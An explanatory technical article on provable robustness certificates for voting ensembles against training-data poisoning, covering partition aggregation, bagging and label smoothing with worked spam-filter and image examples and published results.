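# Provable guarantees for majority votes when some data, inputs or voters are corrupted

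## What does it mean to certify the result of a vote?

Many machine-learning systems decide by vote. Several models, or one model run several times, each give an answer, and the system returns the most common one. Designers usually adopt voting for accuracy, but it also limits what an attacker can do, because someone who corrupts part of the system controls only some of the votes. Under suitable conditions, a designer can prove that corruption up to a stated size cannot change the outcome. Research on such proofs is called certified robustness, and it covers poisoned training data, doctored inputs and, more recently, the documents that a language model retrieves before it answers.

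A mail service runs nine spam filters, each trained on a different share of the messages that users reported. When a new message arrives, seven filters label it spam and two label it legitimate, so the service blocks it. The sender, who wants it delivered, has no access to the filters, but he can open accounts and file false reports that will enter the training data before the service next retrains. If each report reaches only one filter, he needs at least three reports, because three filters must change their votes to reverse the majority. The service can work this out from the vote count without inspecting the filters or guessing the sender's methods.

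In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) define a classifier as a deterministic function of the training set and the input to be labelled. An attacker can therefore corrupt either one. Poisoning corrupts the training data by inserting, deleting, altering or relabelling examples. An input attack alters the item to be labelled and leaves the training data alone. Here, a voter is any component whose output counts as one vote: a model trained on a share of the data, a model run on part of an input, or a separate judge. The corruption budget is the number of training examples, input parts, documents or voters that the attacker may change. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no corruption within a stated budget changes the system's output. The certified radius is the largest budget that the proof covers, which is two for the blocked message.

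### Certified and empirical defences

Many defences come without a proof. Their developers attack them and report that the attacks fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call these empirical defences in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and point out that such evidence shows only that a specific attack failed.

A decade of work on input attacks supports them, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker who adapts to the defence could evade all ten detection methods they examined. Later researchers found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 merely obscured the gradients that attacks follow, and circumvented all seven. Another evaluation broke all thirteen defences it tested, which were published between 2018 and 2020.

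Defences against backdoors, a form of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger in the model, have been tested less rigorously. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on these defences and found that researchers almost never tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image collections that are easy by current standards. When Abad and colleagues reran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

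A certificate proves that no attack within its budget can change the result, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing beyond that budget, which can be small. For certificates that rest on adding random noise to an input, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the certified radius is typically smaller than a change the human eye would miss, and that finding it takes a lot of computation.

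### The counting rule

The claim about three false reports rests on a short argument that uses two quantities, the margin and the spread. Most of the certificates discussed later are versions of this argument. The margin is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, after allowing for the tie-break rule. The spread, written *s*, is the largest number of votes that one corrupted item can change. For example, *s* is 1 if each user report goes to one filter, and 3 if the service copies each report into the training data of three filters.

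The rule is that the result survives *r* corrupted items whenever 2*sr* does not exceed the margin.

The proof compares the winning answer with any one rival. Before the attack, the winner has *w* votes and the rival has *v*. The system needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as preferring the answer that comes first in its list. Let *t* be 1 if a tie between these two would go to the rival and 0 if it would go to the winner. The winner beats this rival exactly when *w* − *v* − *t* is at least zero. The margin *m* is the smallest value of *w* − *v* − *t* over all rivals.

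If the attacker corrupts *r* items, at most *sr* voters change their answers, because each item reaches at most *s* voters. The winner loses at most *sr* votes and the rival gains at most *sr*, so *w* − *v* − *t* falls by at most 2*sr* and is still at least *m* − 2*sr*. If 2*sr* ≤ *m*, this is zero or more, and the winner still beats the rival. The same is true for every rival, so the output does not change.

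The factor of two arises because a vote that switches from the winner to the rival narrows the gap by two. A vote that moves from the winner to a third answer, or from a third answer to the rival, narrows it by only one. The rule covers at most *m* / (2*s*) corrupted items, rounded down.

The blocked message has a margin of 5 from seven votes to two, or 4 if the system resolves ties as "legitimate". With *s* = 1, two corrupted reports can reduce the margin by at most 4, so the worst possible tally is 5 to 4. A third report could make it 4 to 5. With *s* = 3, a single corrupted report can reduce the margin by 6 and turn 7 to 2 into 4 to 5, so the certified radius is zero. Tolerating one corrupted report at that spread requires a margin of at least 6, which a vote of eight to one would give.

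Nine voters choosing between two answers cannot tie, but eight can, so the tie-break rule matters. Suppose the vote is 6 to 2 and *s* = 1. If ties go to the winner, the margin is 4 and two corrupted items are harmless. If ties go to the rival, the margin is 3 and the rule covers only one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use a simpler condition that is safe under any tie-break rule. It requires the winner to lead by at least 2*k* + 1 votes to withstand *k* changes. In this example, it covers one corrupted item instead of two when ties go to the winner.

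Levine and Feizi proved the rule for *s* = 1. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to any spread and to data whose items depend on one another, such as papers in a citation network. They define the robust margin as half the margin above, rounded down, so a vote of 7 to 2 has a robust margin of 2.

The proof requires a voter that the attacker has not reached to answer exactly as before. Neural networks do not meet this requirement by default, because training usually involves random choices and depends on the order of the examples. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples before training and fixed the random seeds, so that the same data always produced the same voter. The proof makes no assumption about whether the voters make errors independently, though this becomes important when asking whether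 the majority is right.

The rule is also pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker controls every voter a corrupted item reaches. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies this assumption as the reason such certificates are often too cautious, since a real model may keep its answer after one or several wrong labels. Cohen and colleagues call a method conservative if it certifies only when it proves that no attack within the budget can succeed, but may fail to certify even when none can. An exact method would always find the true threshold. For *s* = 1, however, the vote counts alone cannot justify a larger certificate, because an attacker who fully controls one more vote than the rule allows can change the result by moving those votes from the winner to the runner-up. A larger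 certificate requires knowledge of how the voters work or which items reach which voters.

With *k* voters, the margin is at most *k*, which occurs when the vote is unanimous, so at *s* = 1 no certificate can cover more than *k*/2 corrupted items.

### The same verdict and the right verdict

The proof does not depend on whether the vote's result is correct. If the blocked message was an ordinary invoice that seven filters misjudged, the certificate is still valid, and two false reports still cannot get the invoice delivered. Ghitu and Wicker call this property, that the output does not change, stability, and the term suits votes in general.

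Stability is measured from the data the system currently holds, and as Ghitu and Wicker note, the guarantee does not require that data to be clean. Suppose the training data already contained two false reports when the filters voted 7 to 2. Every data set within two changes of the current one leads to the same verdict, and the clean data set is one of them, so the service would have blocked the message without the false reports too. If the data contained twenty false reports, the certificate would still hold, but the attacker might already have changed the verdict it certifies.

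Researchers bring correctness back in with a second measurement. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system both classifies correctly and certifies at a given corruption budget. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) writes it as a product of two yes-or-no tests, one for each condition, averaged over the test set. At a budget of zero it equals ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as the budget grows. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report the full decline for 50 voters that each learned from about a fiftieth of CIFAR-10:

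| Training examples inserted or deleted | Test images both correct and certified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.15% |
| 3 | 63.15% |
| 5 | 58.07% |
| 10 | 46.44% |
| 15 | 33.46% |
| 20 | 19.36% |

The maximum for 50 voters is 25 changes. Almost 30% of the images receive a wrong label before any attack, and if the voters agree strongly enough on a wrong label, it is certified too. Certified accuracy excludes those images, which is possible only because the experimenters know the true labels. A deployed service can compute a certificate for each new message from the votes, but it cannot tell from the certificate whether the message was labeled correctly. Papers sometimes blur the distinction between certified and correct by building correctness into the radius. For example, Wang and colleagues set the certified radius to −1 whenever the prediction is wrong.

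*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) explains that accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under the best attack anyone has tried, which is an upper bound. The gap between the two can be wide. Gosch and colleagues used an attack designed for a single model against a vote of 800, and accuracy hardly changed. They do not take this as proof that their certificates are too conservative, because the attack was not adapted to the vote and nobody yet has a good method for adapting one.

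### One input at a time

A certificate applies only to the input whose votes produced it. The nine filters may split differently on the next message, which will have its own radius, perhaps zero. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) likewise describes certification against input attacks as a local guarantee, since it covers the area around one point. Other research on poisoning instead bounds average accuracy over a population of inputs. Levine and Feizi observe that such results assume the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution, and that they give no assurance about any particular input. A certificate for a single vote does not depend on the two distributions matching.

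The exact form of the input matters when an attacker combines poisoning with a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the subject line. A certificate for the message containing the phrase shows that the poisoned filters treat that message as clean filters would. If the phrase alone would have fooled clean filters, the certificate doesn't protect against the attack. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that voting protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would fail without the poisoned training data.

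Each certificate covers a single test input, so Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy, which counts certificates, lets the attacker spend the whole budget afresh on every input, with a different set of poisoned examples each time. A real attacker poisons the data once. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two test inputs and a budget large enough to overturn either prediction but not both together. Counting certificates gives 0%, but the attacker can never push accuracy below 50%. They computed both figures for a budget of one training example. On CIFAR-10 with 50 voters, they got 67.85% with a fresh budget for each input and 68.79% with one shared budget, and on MNIST the two figures were the same. Gaps at larger budgets are harder to compute. Collective certificates, which bound the damage to many predictions at once, are designed to take advantage of these gaps. Wang and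 colleagues reserve "certified accuracy" for the shared budget and call the other quantity "certified fraction", but most papers, and the sections below, use "certified accuracy" for the fresh budget.

### How to count poison

The meaning of a certified radius depends on what it counts. Levine and Feizi's general method measures poisoning by symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in only one of the two versions of the training set. Wang and Feizi equivalently describe it as the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns one set into the other. Adding a false report therefore counts as one, while changing the label on an existing report counts as two, because the old version is removed and a new one is inserted. In work that considers only wrong labels, the same label change counts as one.

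| Work | What the attacker may corrupt | Insertion or deletion | Alteration or relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, general method | whole training examples | 1 | 2 |
| Levine and Feizi, label-flip method | labels only | not allowed | 1 |
| Ghitu and Wicker | whole training examples | 1 | 2 |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | labels only | not allowed | 1 |
| Gosch and colleagues, labels | labels of items in a network | not allowed | 1 |
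| Gosch and colleagues, links | links between items | 1 | 2 |

An alteration counts twice because it can affect two votes. If a system assigns each example to a voter based on the example's content, altering the content may move the example from one voter to another. One can record this as two corruptions with a spread of 1 or as one corruption with a spread of 2, and the counting rule gives the same answer either way. For the vote of 7 to 2, the certificate covers two added false reports but only one altered report.

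Definitions of the radius also differ by one. Ghitu and Wicker define the stability radius as the smallest number of changes that can alter the output, so the blocked message would have a radius of three instead of two.

These conventions affect how published results compare. With 50 voters on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against nine changes under their general method and against 25 under their label-flip method. The nine changes are measured in symmetric difference, so they cover nine inserted images but only four altered ones, while the 25 changes are wrong labels. The two methods also assume different attackers. In the label-flip setting the attacker cannot corrupt the images, so every voter can learn from all of them and needs only its own share of the labels.

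## How does training voters on separate parts of the data limit poisoning?

The counting rule gives a useful certificate only when each corrupted item reaches few voters. Classical voting methods train each model on a large random sample, often half the data, in which case one poisoned example lands in about half of the training sets. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, gives each example to exactly one voter, so a poisoned example reaches only that voter. The method has four steps.

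1. Choose the number of parts, *k*, and a hash function, which turns any example into a whole number and always gives the same number for the same example.
2. Divide each example's number by *k*. The remainder, from 0 to *k* − 1, is the part to which the example belongs.
3. Train one voter on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
4. Run all *k* voters on the new input and return the most common answer. If two answers tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

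With nine spam filters, a report whose hash is 4,127 goes to part 5, because 4,127 divided by 9 leaves a remainder of 5. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. These sums take far more values than there are parts, which keeps the parts roughly equal in size.

### What the hash may depend on

Suppose the mail service instead assigned reports to the nine filters in rotation, with the first in the file going to filter 1, the second to filter 2 and so on. A spammer who inserted one false report near the top of the file would shift every later report to the next filter. All nine training sets would change, so the spread would be nine. Cutting the file into nine equal blocks has the same flaw, because an extra report moves the boundaries between blocks. If the hash depends only on a report's own content, inserting, deleting or reordering other reports cannot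 move that report to a different filter.

Gosch and colleagues state a more general requirement that lets an item's part also depend on data the attacker cannot corrupt, but never on another corruptible item. For example, when an attacker can corrupt the links in a citation network, they assign each link to a part by hashing the features of the two papers it joins. They assume these features are clean.

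The voters must also stay separate during training. Levine and Feizi noticed that the image-recognition code they had adapted rescaled every picture using constants computed from the entire training set, even when a network trained on only a small part of it. One poisoned image could have influenced every voter through these shared constants, which would have made the certificate invalid. They therefore computed the constants separately for each part.

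### Repeatable training

An unchanged part of the data must always produce the same voter, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. They sort images by pixel values, with the label attached as one more value.

Each voter gets its own seed, equal to the number of its part. The proof would also hold with a single shared seed, but sharing makes the voters' mistakes more alike. With 3,000 voters on MNIST, the average voter was equally accurate either way, but separate seeds raised the accuracy of the vote from 92.90% to 93.36%. Levine and Feizi suspect that a shared seed crops the training images in the same pattern for every voter and so gives them all the same bias. The typical radius was slightly larger with the shared seed, 513 against 509, plausibly because similar voters agree more often.

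### The theorem

As in the counting rule, let the winner have *w* votes and a rival *v*, and let *t* be 1 if a tie between them would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. The certified radius is

*ρ* = ⌊(*w* − max(*v* + *t*)) / 2⌋

where the maximum runs over all rivals and the brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi prove that every training set within *ρ* insertions and deletions of the current one leads to the same answer.

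The counting rule applies here with a spread of 1, and the proof only has to establish that spread. A part can change only if an inserted or deleted example hashes to it. So *r* changes alter at most *r* parts, and the voters trained on the other parts stay the same.

Suppose 50 voters classify a photograph: 30 answer "cat", 12 answer "dog" and the other eight are split among other labels. If ties go to the label that comes first alphabetically, "cat" beats "dog" in a tie, so the radius is (30 − 12) / 2 = 9. Nine voters switching from "cat" to "dog" would produce a tie at 21 each, which "cat" wins. If "dog" had 30 votes and "cat" had 12, "dog" would lose a tie, so one is added to the count for "cat". This gives (30 − 13) / 2 = 8.5, which rounds down to a radius of 8.

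### Poison aimed at chosen voters

An attacker who knows the hash can work out which part any poisoned example will go to. If the hash adds up an image's pixel values, brightening a few pixels is enough to move the image to another part. The certificate still holds even if the attacker aims all the poison at the most vulnerable voters.

An attacker cannot defeat the guarantee by choosing which parts to poison, because the proof limits only how many parts change. In the first tally, his best plan is to put one poisoned example in the part of each of several voters that answered "cat", switching their votes to "dog". Nine examples produce a 21–21 tie, which "cat" still wins, so he needs a tenth. Mohgaonkar and colleagues formalise this plan for wrong labels and show that it is exactly the worst case the formula assumes. Once a voter has switched, adding more poisoned examples to its part has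 no further effect, because it has only one vote.

Choosing which parts of the data to poison helps an attacker more than poisoning at random, though by less than one might expect. If 200 poisoned examples fell at random among 1,200 parts, they would reach about 184 different parts on average, and careful aim would raise that to 200. Aim would also let the attacker avoid voters that already favour his answer, and the certificate assumes that he aims perfectly.

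Wang and Feizi report that the pixel sum led some researchers to assume, wrongly in their view, that attackers can easily choose which voter receives their poisoned data. To make this harder, they propose a hash that multiplies each pixel value by a randomly chosen weight, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing the total by a large prime number. Using two such sums, they calculated that the chance of any two of 1.28 million images sharing a hash value was at most about one in 10<sup>17</sup>, so the hash can also be used to sort the images before training. The certified radius is calculated from the votes in the same way with either hash.

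### Certificates computed on poisoned data

A certificate also holds when a service's data already contain poison, as the example of the two false reports showed. Levine and Feizi's theorem compares an original training set with a poisoned version of it, but the proof does not require the original set to be clean.

The distance between two training sets is the same in both directions. If an attacker inserted nine examples into the clean set to produce the collected set, deleting those nine restores the clean set. A radius of nine computed on the collected set therefore covers the clean set. Gosch and colleagues prove the same symmetry for a distance that adds up changed labels and changed links in a network.

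The service cannot observe how many changes the attacker made, so the conclusion depends on an assumption about that number. An attacker who makes enough changes can produce a wrong answer with its own certificate, but the theorem gives a minimum number of changes for this. Suppose the clean data give "cat" a radius of *ρ* and the poisoned data give "dog" a radius of *q*. Undoing the attacker's changes one at a time turns the poisoned set back into the clean one. If there were *ρ* + *q* changes or fewer, some set along the way would lie within *q* changes of the poisoned set and within *ρ* of the clean set. That set would have to produce both "dog" and "cat", which is impossible. The attacker therefore needs at least *ρ* + *q* + 1 changes.

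With 30 clean votes for "cat" and 12 for "dog", *ρ* is 9. To give "dog" a radius of 10, the attacker needs at least 20 changes. If each of the 20 switches a vote, the tally becomes 32 for "dog" and 10 for "cat", and the formula gives (32 − 11) / 2, which rounds down to 10.

### When only the labels can be wrong

In some systems the attacker can change the labels but not the examples. A company might take its own photographs and pay outside workers to label them. Levine and Feizi designed their label-flip method for this case. It uses semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones. In this example, each voter would train on all the photographs but use the labels from only one part of the data.

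Because the photographs are fixed, the company can now safely sort them by pixel values and assign them to the parts in turn, so that the parts differ in size by at most one photograph. With 3,000 parts on MNIST, replacing the hash with this method raised the average voter's accuracy from 55.04% to 57.65% and the median radius from 606 to 645. Levine and Feizi attribute the gain to the fact that accuracy usually climbs quickly with the first few examples and then levels off, so a voter with too few examples loses more accuracy than a voter with extra ones gains.

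Training 3,000 networks on the full set of images would be very slow. Levine and Feizi instead trained one network to extract features from the unlabelled images, then trained a small classifier for each part on those features and that part's labels. A wrong label still reaches only one voter, because the shared features do not depend on labels. The theorem has the same formula as before, except that *ρ* is now the number of changed labels.

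The certificate also assumes that the unlabelled data are clean. Every voter relies on features learned from all the images, so a single corrupted image could affect all the votes. Inserting an image could also move other images to different parts of the data. The certificate does not cover either attack, however small.

Levine and Feizi showed how strong the guarantee can be under this assumption, using the 13,007 MNIST training images of ones and sevens. They created a separate voter for every label. A standard clustering method first sorted the clean images into two groups without using any labels, so each voter only had to decide, from its single label, which group was the ones and which was the sevens. The vote classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and every one of those answers was certified against 5,952 wrong labels, or 45.8% of the total.

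### How many parts?

The table gives Levine and Feizi's 2020 results for increasing numbers of parts. The median radius is the largest corruption budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The last column converts this radius into the winner's approximate lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes.

| Data and attack | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Lead at that radius |
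|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 75% |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 34% |
| MNIST, wrong labels | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 | 81% |
| MNIST, wrong labels | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 36% |
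| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | – |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | 78% |

The radius is roughly half the number of voters multiplied by the winner's lead. More parts mean more voters, but each voter learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes, which shrinks the lead. Adding parts therefore increases the radius only if the lead shrinks more slowly than the number of voters grows.

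On MNIST, going from 1,200 parts to 3,000 multiplied the number of voters by 2.5 but cut the lead by a little more than half, so the median radius rose by only 14%. On CIFAR-10, using five times as many voters cut the lead to about one-ninth of its size and the median radius from 9 to 5. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right less than half the time even without an attack, so it had no median radius. The drop was even sharper on a collection of German traffic signs, where going from 50 parts to 100 reduced the vote's accuracy from 89.20% to 55.90% and the median radius from 20 to 4.

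In the label version, the voters share features learned from all the images and can work with few labels. The winning class's lead on CIFAR-10 hardly fell between 50 and 250 parts, so the radius grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. The 392 wrong labels tolerated at 1,000 parts compare with 175 for the earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which relied on random label changes.

A vote can be much more accurate than its voters. When MNIST was split into 3,000 parts, the average voter was wrong half the time, but the vote was right on 93% of images because the wrong answers were scattered over the nine other digits. The average CIFAR-10 voter was right more often, on 56% of images, but the vote reached only 70%, which suggests that the voters often made the same mistakes.

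Wang and Feizi later tried the method on a much harder task, a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. A single network trained on all the data was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a vote with three parts and 18.3% for one with 16. The votes could be certified against only a few inserted or deleted images, at most one with three parts and eight with 16. The voters were narrower than the single network to save computation, but this explains little of the lost accuracy. A network of the width used for four parts reached 50.7% when trained on all the data, while the vote of four such networks reached 32.1%.

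Training sixteen of the narrower networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model, but classifying images with them took roughly six to eight times as long.

To choose the number of parts, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples one voter needs to come close to the target accuracy. If a spam filter needs 10,000 reports to work well and the service has 90,000, nine filters are about the limit. A designer can find out how many examples a voter needs by training single models on small fractions of the data, without building the whole system. Wang and Feizi are deliberately cautious in using one voter's accuracy as a low estimate of the vote's accuracy, because in their experiments voting added least where accuracy was already high.

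Labels can run out much sooner than images. In Cora-ML, a citation network whose papers fall into seven classes, Gosch and colleagues found that 281 parts would leave each voter with about four labels, too few to cover every class. With 80 parts, accuracy was already close to 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single model. They recovered most of the loss by having each voter use the labels in its own part to guess labels for more papers, then train on the guesses. Since no guess uses a label from another part, the spread is still 1. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have since questioned whether strong certificates against wrong labels require so many parts.

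### Attacks beyond the certified radius

A vote may also resist attacks much larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi tested this on ImageNet with a simple backdoor. They added a black square to some training images, relabelled those images as one class, and measured how often test images with the square were classified as that class. With 32 poisoned images and a square of 16 by 16 pixels, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the single model and 23% against a vote of 16 models. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded at least 97% of the time against both. When the square was a single pixel and 1,281 images were poisoned, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against the single model and 0.35% against the vote.

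When the data is split, each part has about the same percentage of poison as the whole but fewer poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi conclude that splitting gives extra protection only when an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples to succeed, whatever their percentage. An attacker could remove this protection by designing poison that works in small numbers. The protection is also much less useful when the vote is inaccurate, and the vote of 16 was right on only 18% of clean images.

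*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) also found that, when a fifth of the training data was poisoned, splitting the data into more parts reduced the system's overall accuracy as well as the errors the attacker wanted. With the number of parts the researchers chose, those targeted errors stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but reached 28% when 40% was poisoned.

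## What changes when the training subsets are drawn at random?

Partition aggregation gives each training example to one voter. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each voter on its own random subsample, so an example can appear in many training sets or in none. The counting rule needs a fixed limit on how many voters each example can reach, and bagging doesn't provide one. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging still has a certificate by bounding the fraction of all possible subsamples that the poison can reach.

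### Vote shares over every possible subsample

The system builds each subsample as an ordered list of *k* examples, drawn at random with replacement from the *n* training examples. *k* is the number of examples each voter learns from, not the number of voters. With *n* = 60,000 and *k* = 100, the number of equally likely lists has 478 digits.

Jia and colleagues imagine training a voter on every list. An answer's vote share is the fraction of these voters that give it, and the ideal vote returns the answer with the largest share. If training involves random choices, the share averages over those too, so bagging, unlike partition aggregation, does not need training to be repeatable.

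Suppose an attacker alters *r* examples. One random pick misses them all with probability 1 − *r*/*n*, so a whole list misses them with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Voters trained on those lists answer as they did before the attack. The remaining lists are a fraction *q* = 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the total. In the worst case the attacker controls every voter trained on them, which takes *q* from the winner's share and adds *q* to a rival's. The verdict therefore survives if 2*q* is smaller than the gap *g* between the top two shares. This is the counting rule again, with fractions in place of votes. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius:

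*r*\* = ⌈*n*(1 − (1 − *g*/2)<sup>1/*k*</sup>) − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The full theorem also subtracts two rounding terms, each smaller than 1/*n*<sup>*k*</sup>, which are negligible here.

Suppose *n* = 60,000, *k* = 100, and 88% of the possible voters label an image "cat" while 8% label it "dog", so *g* = 0.8. The formula gives 305. Altering 305 examples touches 39.93% of the lists, which can lower the vote for "cat" to 48.07% and raise the vote for "dog" to 47.93%. Altering one more example touches 40.03% of the lists, which is enough to put "dog" ahead.

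### Finding the worst case

Inserting or deleting examples changes the size of the training set, which makes every untouched list slightly less or more likely. To handle this, Jia and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics about how best to guess which of two distributions produced a single observation. The best strategy ranks the possible observations by how much more likely each is under one distribution than under the other, and works down the ranking.

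For bagging, each observation is a list of examples, and the two distributions come from drawing lists at random from the clean data and from the poisoned data. Lists that contain a deleted or altered original can come only from the clean data, lists that contain poison only from the poisoned data, and lists made entirely of untouched examples from either. The winner loses the most when as many of its votes as possible come from lists that the attack eliminates. A rival gains the most when all its original votes come from untouched lists and it also receives the vote from every new list. These two extremes give a lower bound on the winner's share after the attack and an upper bound on the rival's. The radius is the largest *r* at which the lower bound still exceeds the upper bound.

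For the same image, the formulas give a different radius for each kind of attack:

| Attack | Certified radius when *n* = 60,000, *k* = 100, *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Alterations only | 305 |
| Insertions only | 353 |
| Deletions only | 957 |

Deletion does the least damage because it creates no poisoned lists that could add votes for the rival. Insertion creates poisoned lists but eliminates none of the original lists, while alteration creates poisoned lists and eliminates original ones. Jia and colleagues also certified against attackers who mix all three, and in their experiments the results were the same as for alterations alone. They count an alteration as one corruption, whereas Levine and Feizi count it as two.

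A second theorem shows that the radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any larger number of poisoned examples, Jia and colleagues construct a learning algorithm that has the same vote shares on the clean data but whose winning label loses or ties on some poisoned version. This algorithm is artificial because it chooses its answer by which of the lists described above it receives, ignoring what the examples look like. A real neural network might withstand far more poisoned examples, since one bad image among 100 will not always change its answer. The theorem also leaves open whether another way of choosing the training sets would do better.

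### Estimating the shares from a finite number of voters

Nobody can train a voter on every list, so Jia and colleagues train *N* voters, usually 1,000, on independently drawn lists and count their answers. The count for any answer follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson method converts such a count into a bound on the true share. The winner's lower bound is the smallest true share at which the probability of a count at least this high reaches a small, preset value. A similar calculation gives an upper bound for the runner-up. The system uses the gap between the two bounds as *g* and abstains if the winner's lower bound does not exceed the runner-up's upper bound.

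The bounds can be wrong, because an unlucky set of draws may overstate the winner's support. The designer therefore chooses a failure probability, *α*, which Jia and colleagues set at 0.1%. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) points out that, for sampled certificates in general, more samples reduce the chance of error, but only infinitely many would remove it.

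Even a unanimous sample leaves some doubt. Suppose the nine spam filters are trained on random subsamples instead of separate parts, and all nine label a message as spam. With *α* at 0.1% and two possible labels, the lower bound on the share for "spam" is only 43%, so the system abstains. The bound would exceed 50% only if at least eleven filters agreed. With filters trained on separate parts, nine unanimous votes would have certified the verdict against four inserted or deleted reports.

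With 1,000 voters the loss is much smaller. One set of voters can also serve many test inputs, which avoids training 1,000 new models for each. Jia and colleagues divide *α* by the number of inputs, which is called the Bonferroni correction. For 10,000 test images, each certificate has at most a one in ten million chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.1%. This holds even though the same voters produce all the certificates, because the probability of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. A mail service that classifies messages indefinitely would have to decide in advance how many messages one set of voters will certify.

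Dividing the allowed error probability among the images reduces the certified radius only slightly. With *n* = 60,000, *k* = 100 and ten labels, a true vote share of 100% would give a radius of 414 altered examples. A unanimous sample of 1,000 voters certifies a radius of 403 if it is used for one image and 393 if it is used for 10,000. With 10,000 voters, the radius for 10,000 images would rise to 412.

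Estimating the vote shares reduces the gap that can be certified, and the reduction is larger when the vote is not unanimous. To certify the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example across 10,000 images, about 950 of the 1,000 voters must agree if all the others choose the same rival. The gap in the sample is then 0.9, which is 0.1 more than the gap that can be certified.

### Independent draws and shared errors

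The binomial calculation requires independent draws, which the designer can ensure by using a sound random number generator. Independence only makes the 1,000 filters a fair sample of the filters that the system might have trained. The calculation is still valid if the filters tend to make the same mistakes. If 90% of all possible lists produce a filter that mistakes a particular invoice for spam, about 900 of the 1,000 filters will make that mistake, and bagging will certify the wrong verdict.

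The attacker must not be able to predict the draws. The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all lists, and the 1,000 trained voters are a sample used to estimate that vote. If the attacker knew in advance which lists the system would use, he could poison examples that appear in several of them. The sample would then no longer represent the poisoned data fairly, and the stated failure probability would not apply. A service can prevent this by drawing the lists with fresh randomness after collecting the data.

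### Certified accuracy in practice

In 2020, Jia and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST with 1,000 voters, each trained on 100 images. They reported a certified accuracy of 91.1%, at a confidence level of 99.9%, against an attacker who could alter, insert or delete any 100 images in the training set of 60,000.

Choosing the subsample size involves much the same trade-off as choosing the number of parts in partition aggregation. Larger subsamples made the vote more accurate on clean data, but certified accuracy fell faster as the attack grew because more subsamples contained poisoned data. Jia and colleagues used 30 images per voter as their default on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10, where each voter needs more data. Changing *α* had little effect.

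Voters can also start from the features of a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, features from a network trained on ImageNet raised certified accuracy significantly when each voter trained on only 100 images. The certificate then holds only if nobody poisoned the pretrained network, because all the voters share it.

### Random labels instead of random subsamples

A system can also train on all the examples and randomize their labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) developed this defense against attackers who can change only the labels. Others had used randomized smoothing to protect a classifier from altered inputs by classifying many noisy copies of each input. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat training a model and classifying one input as a single function, and add the noise to the training labels instead.

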